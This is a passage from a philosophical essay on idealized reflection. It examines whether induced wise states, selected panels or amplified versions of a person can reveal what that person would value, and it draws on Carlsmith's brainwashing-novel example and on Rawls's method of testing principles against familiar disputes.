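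In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers part of Rosati's case by counting personal ideals among the things that motivate people. If the blunt woman wishes she were kinder, a kinder self's advice connects with something she cares about, but this doesn't help if she has no such wish.

Inducing a wise state is usually a much smaller change than giving someone full information, and Jonas is still recognizably himself after a minute of self-distancing. But wise reasoning isn't neutral about values, because looking for a compromise favors people who value agreement. An abolitionist in 1850, put in a state that made compromise with slaveholders more attractive, might have reasoned more "wisely" by the usual measures and reached a worse conclusion. Recognizing the limits of one's knowledge seems less likely to favor particular values. Since the features of wise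 reasoning can vary separately, a theory could include humility and attention to other perspectives without requiring people to seek a compromise.

Carlsmith shows how hard it is to draw a general line between insight and manipulation. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Readers think afterward that the book opened their eyes, while an altruist who hasn't read it may see it as brainwashing. If there is no independent truth about values, it is unclear who is right. The readers' approval proves little, since successful brainwashing would produce it too. Whether the same method could have persuaded them of anything at all is a possible test but an imperfect one, because people also come to love whichever town they grow up in, and few would call that brainwashing.

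Induced states are useful here because they are short-lived. Jonas can agree in advance to try self-distancing, reach a conclusion, and review it the next day in his usual frame of mind. If he agrees to the method beforehand and accepts the conclusion both during the change and after it, there is much less reason to think the method replaced his values. The reader of the novel can't go back in this way. The test will sometimes reject good conclusions, because Jonas may be angry again the next day, but he can repeat it on several days.

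The same objection is harder to answer when we select people. A selected panel leaves Jonas's values unchanged but can ignore them entirely. That is acceptable if the panel is discovering a good that is the same for everyone, but not if the question is what Jonas himself would value.

### Signs of wisdom and causes of it

The qualities that distinguish wise people may not be the ones that make a given person wiser, since patterns across people often don't hold within one person. This is less of a problem for selecting wise people than for inducing wise states. Suppose people who have nursed a dying parent tend to reason more wisely. A panel could recruit such people without knowing why they reason better, but nobody could produce the same effect with an instruction.

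A theory of how to induce wise reasoning should therefore rely on randomized experiments, not on descriptions of wise people. Even these experiments usually measure an average effect. If an instruction improved two thirds of people by 0.6 standard deviations and made the rest worse by 0.3, the average gain would still be 0.3. A theory concerned with each person's own values would require knowing who improved and who got worse.

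The case for amplifying is the weakest. Studies of wise people show how they reason with ordinary memories and amounts of time, so they don't show whether the same habits would still work in someone with vastly more information. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light that the present Carlsmith can't understand. This being calls it a terrible mistake to create happy puppies instead, and Carlsmith doesn't know whether to trust him. A modest increase in time and information, which lets the person follow each step, is easier to defend.

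### From quarrels to basic values

Most studies of wise reasoning concern conflicts between people who know each other, while idealized reflection is supposed to settle what is worth valuing. Johnson and colleagues list features that make a problem impossible to solve by calculation, such as values that people can't measure on a single scale and choices that change what the chooser wants. These two features are common in family conflicts and in questions about basic values, which is some reason to expect the findings to carry over. But the same instruction may not help with both kinds of problem.

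Rawls offers a way around part of the problem. He wanted his judges to decide real and familiar conflicts rather than questions about basic values. He then looked for general principles that would give the same results. For example, judges might decide a series of disputes between a daughter who cared for an aging parent and a son who needs the money more. A principle about merit and need passes the test if someone applying it carefully would reach the same decisions, and fails if it contradicts even one of them or gives no answer. People would then need to be in a wise state only when deciding conflicts like these, the kind of problem on which psychologists have some evidence.

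The principles still have to apply to cases beyond the ones that support them. Two principles might give the same answer in every familiar inheritance dispute but different answers about how much the living should leave to people who won't be born for centuries. Judgments about familiar cases couldn't show which principle is right.
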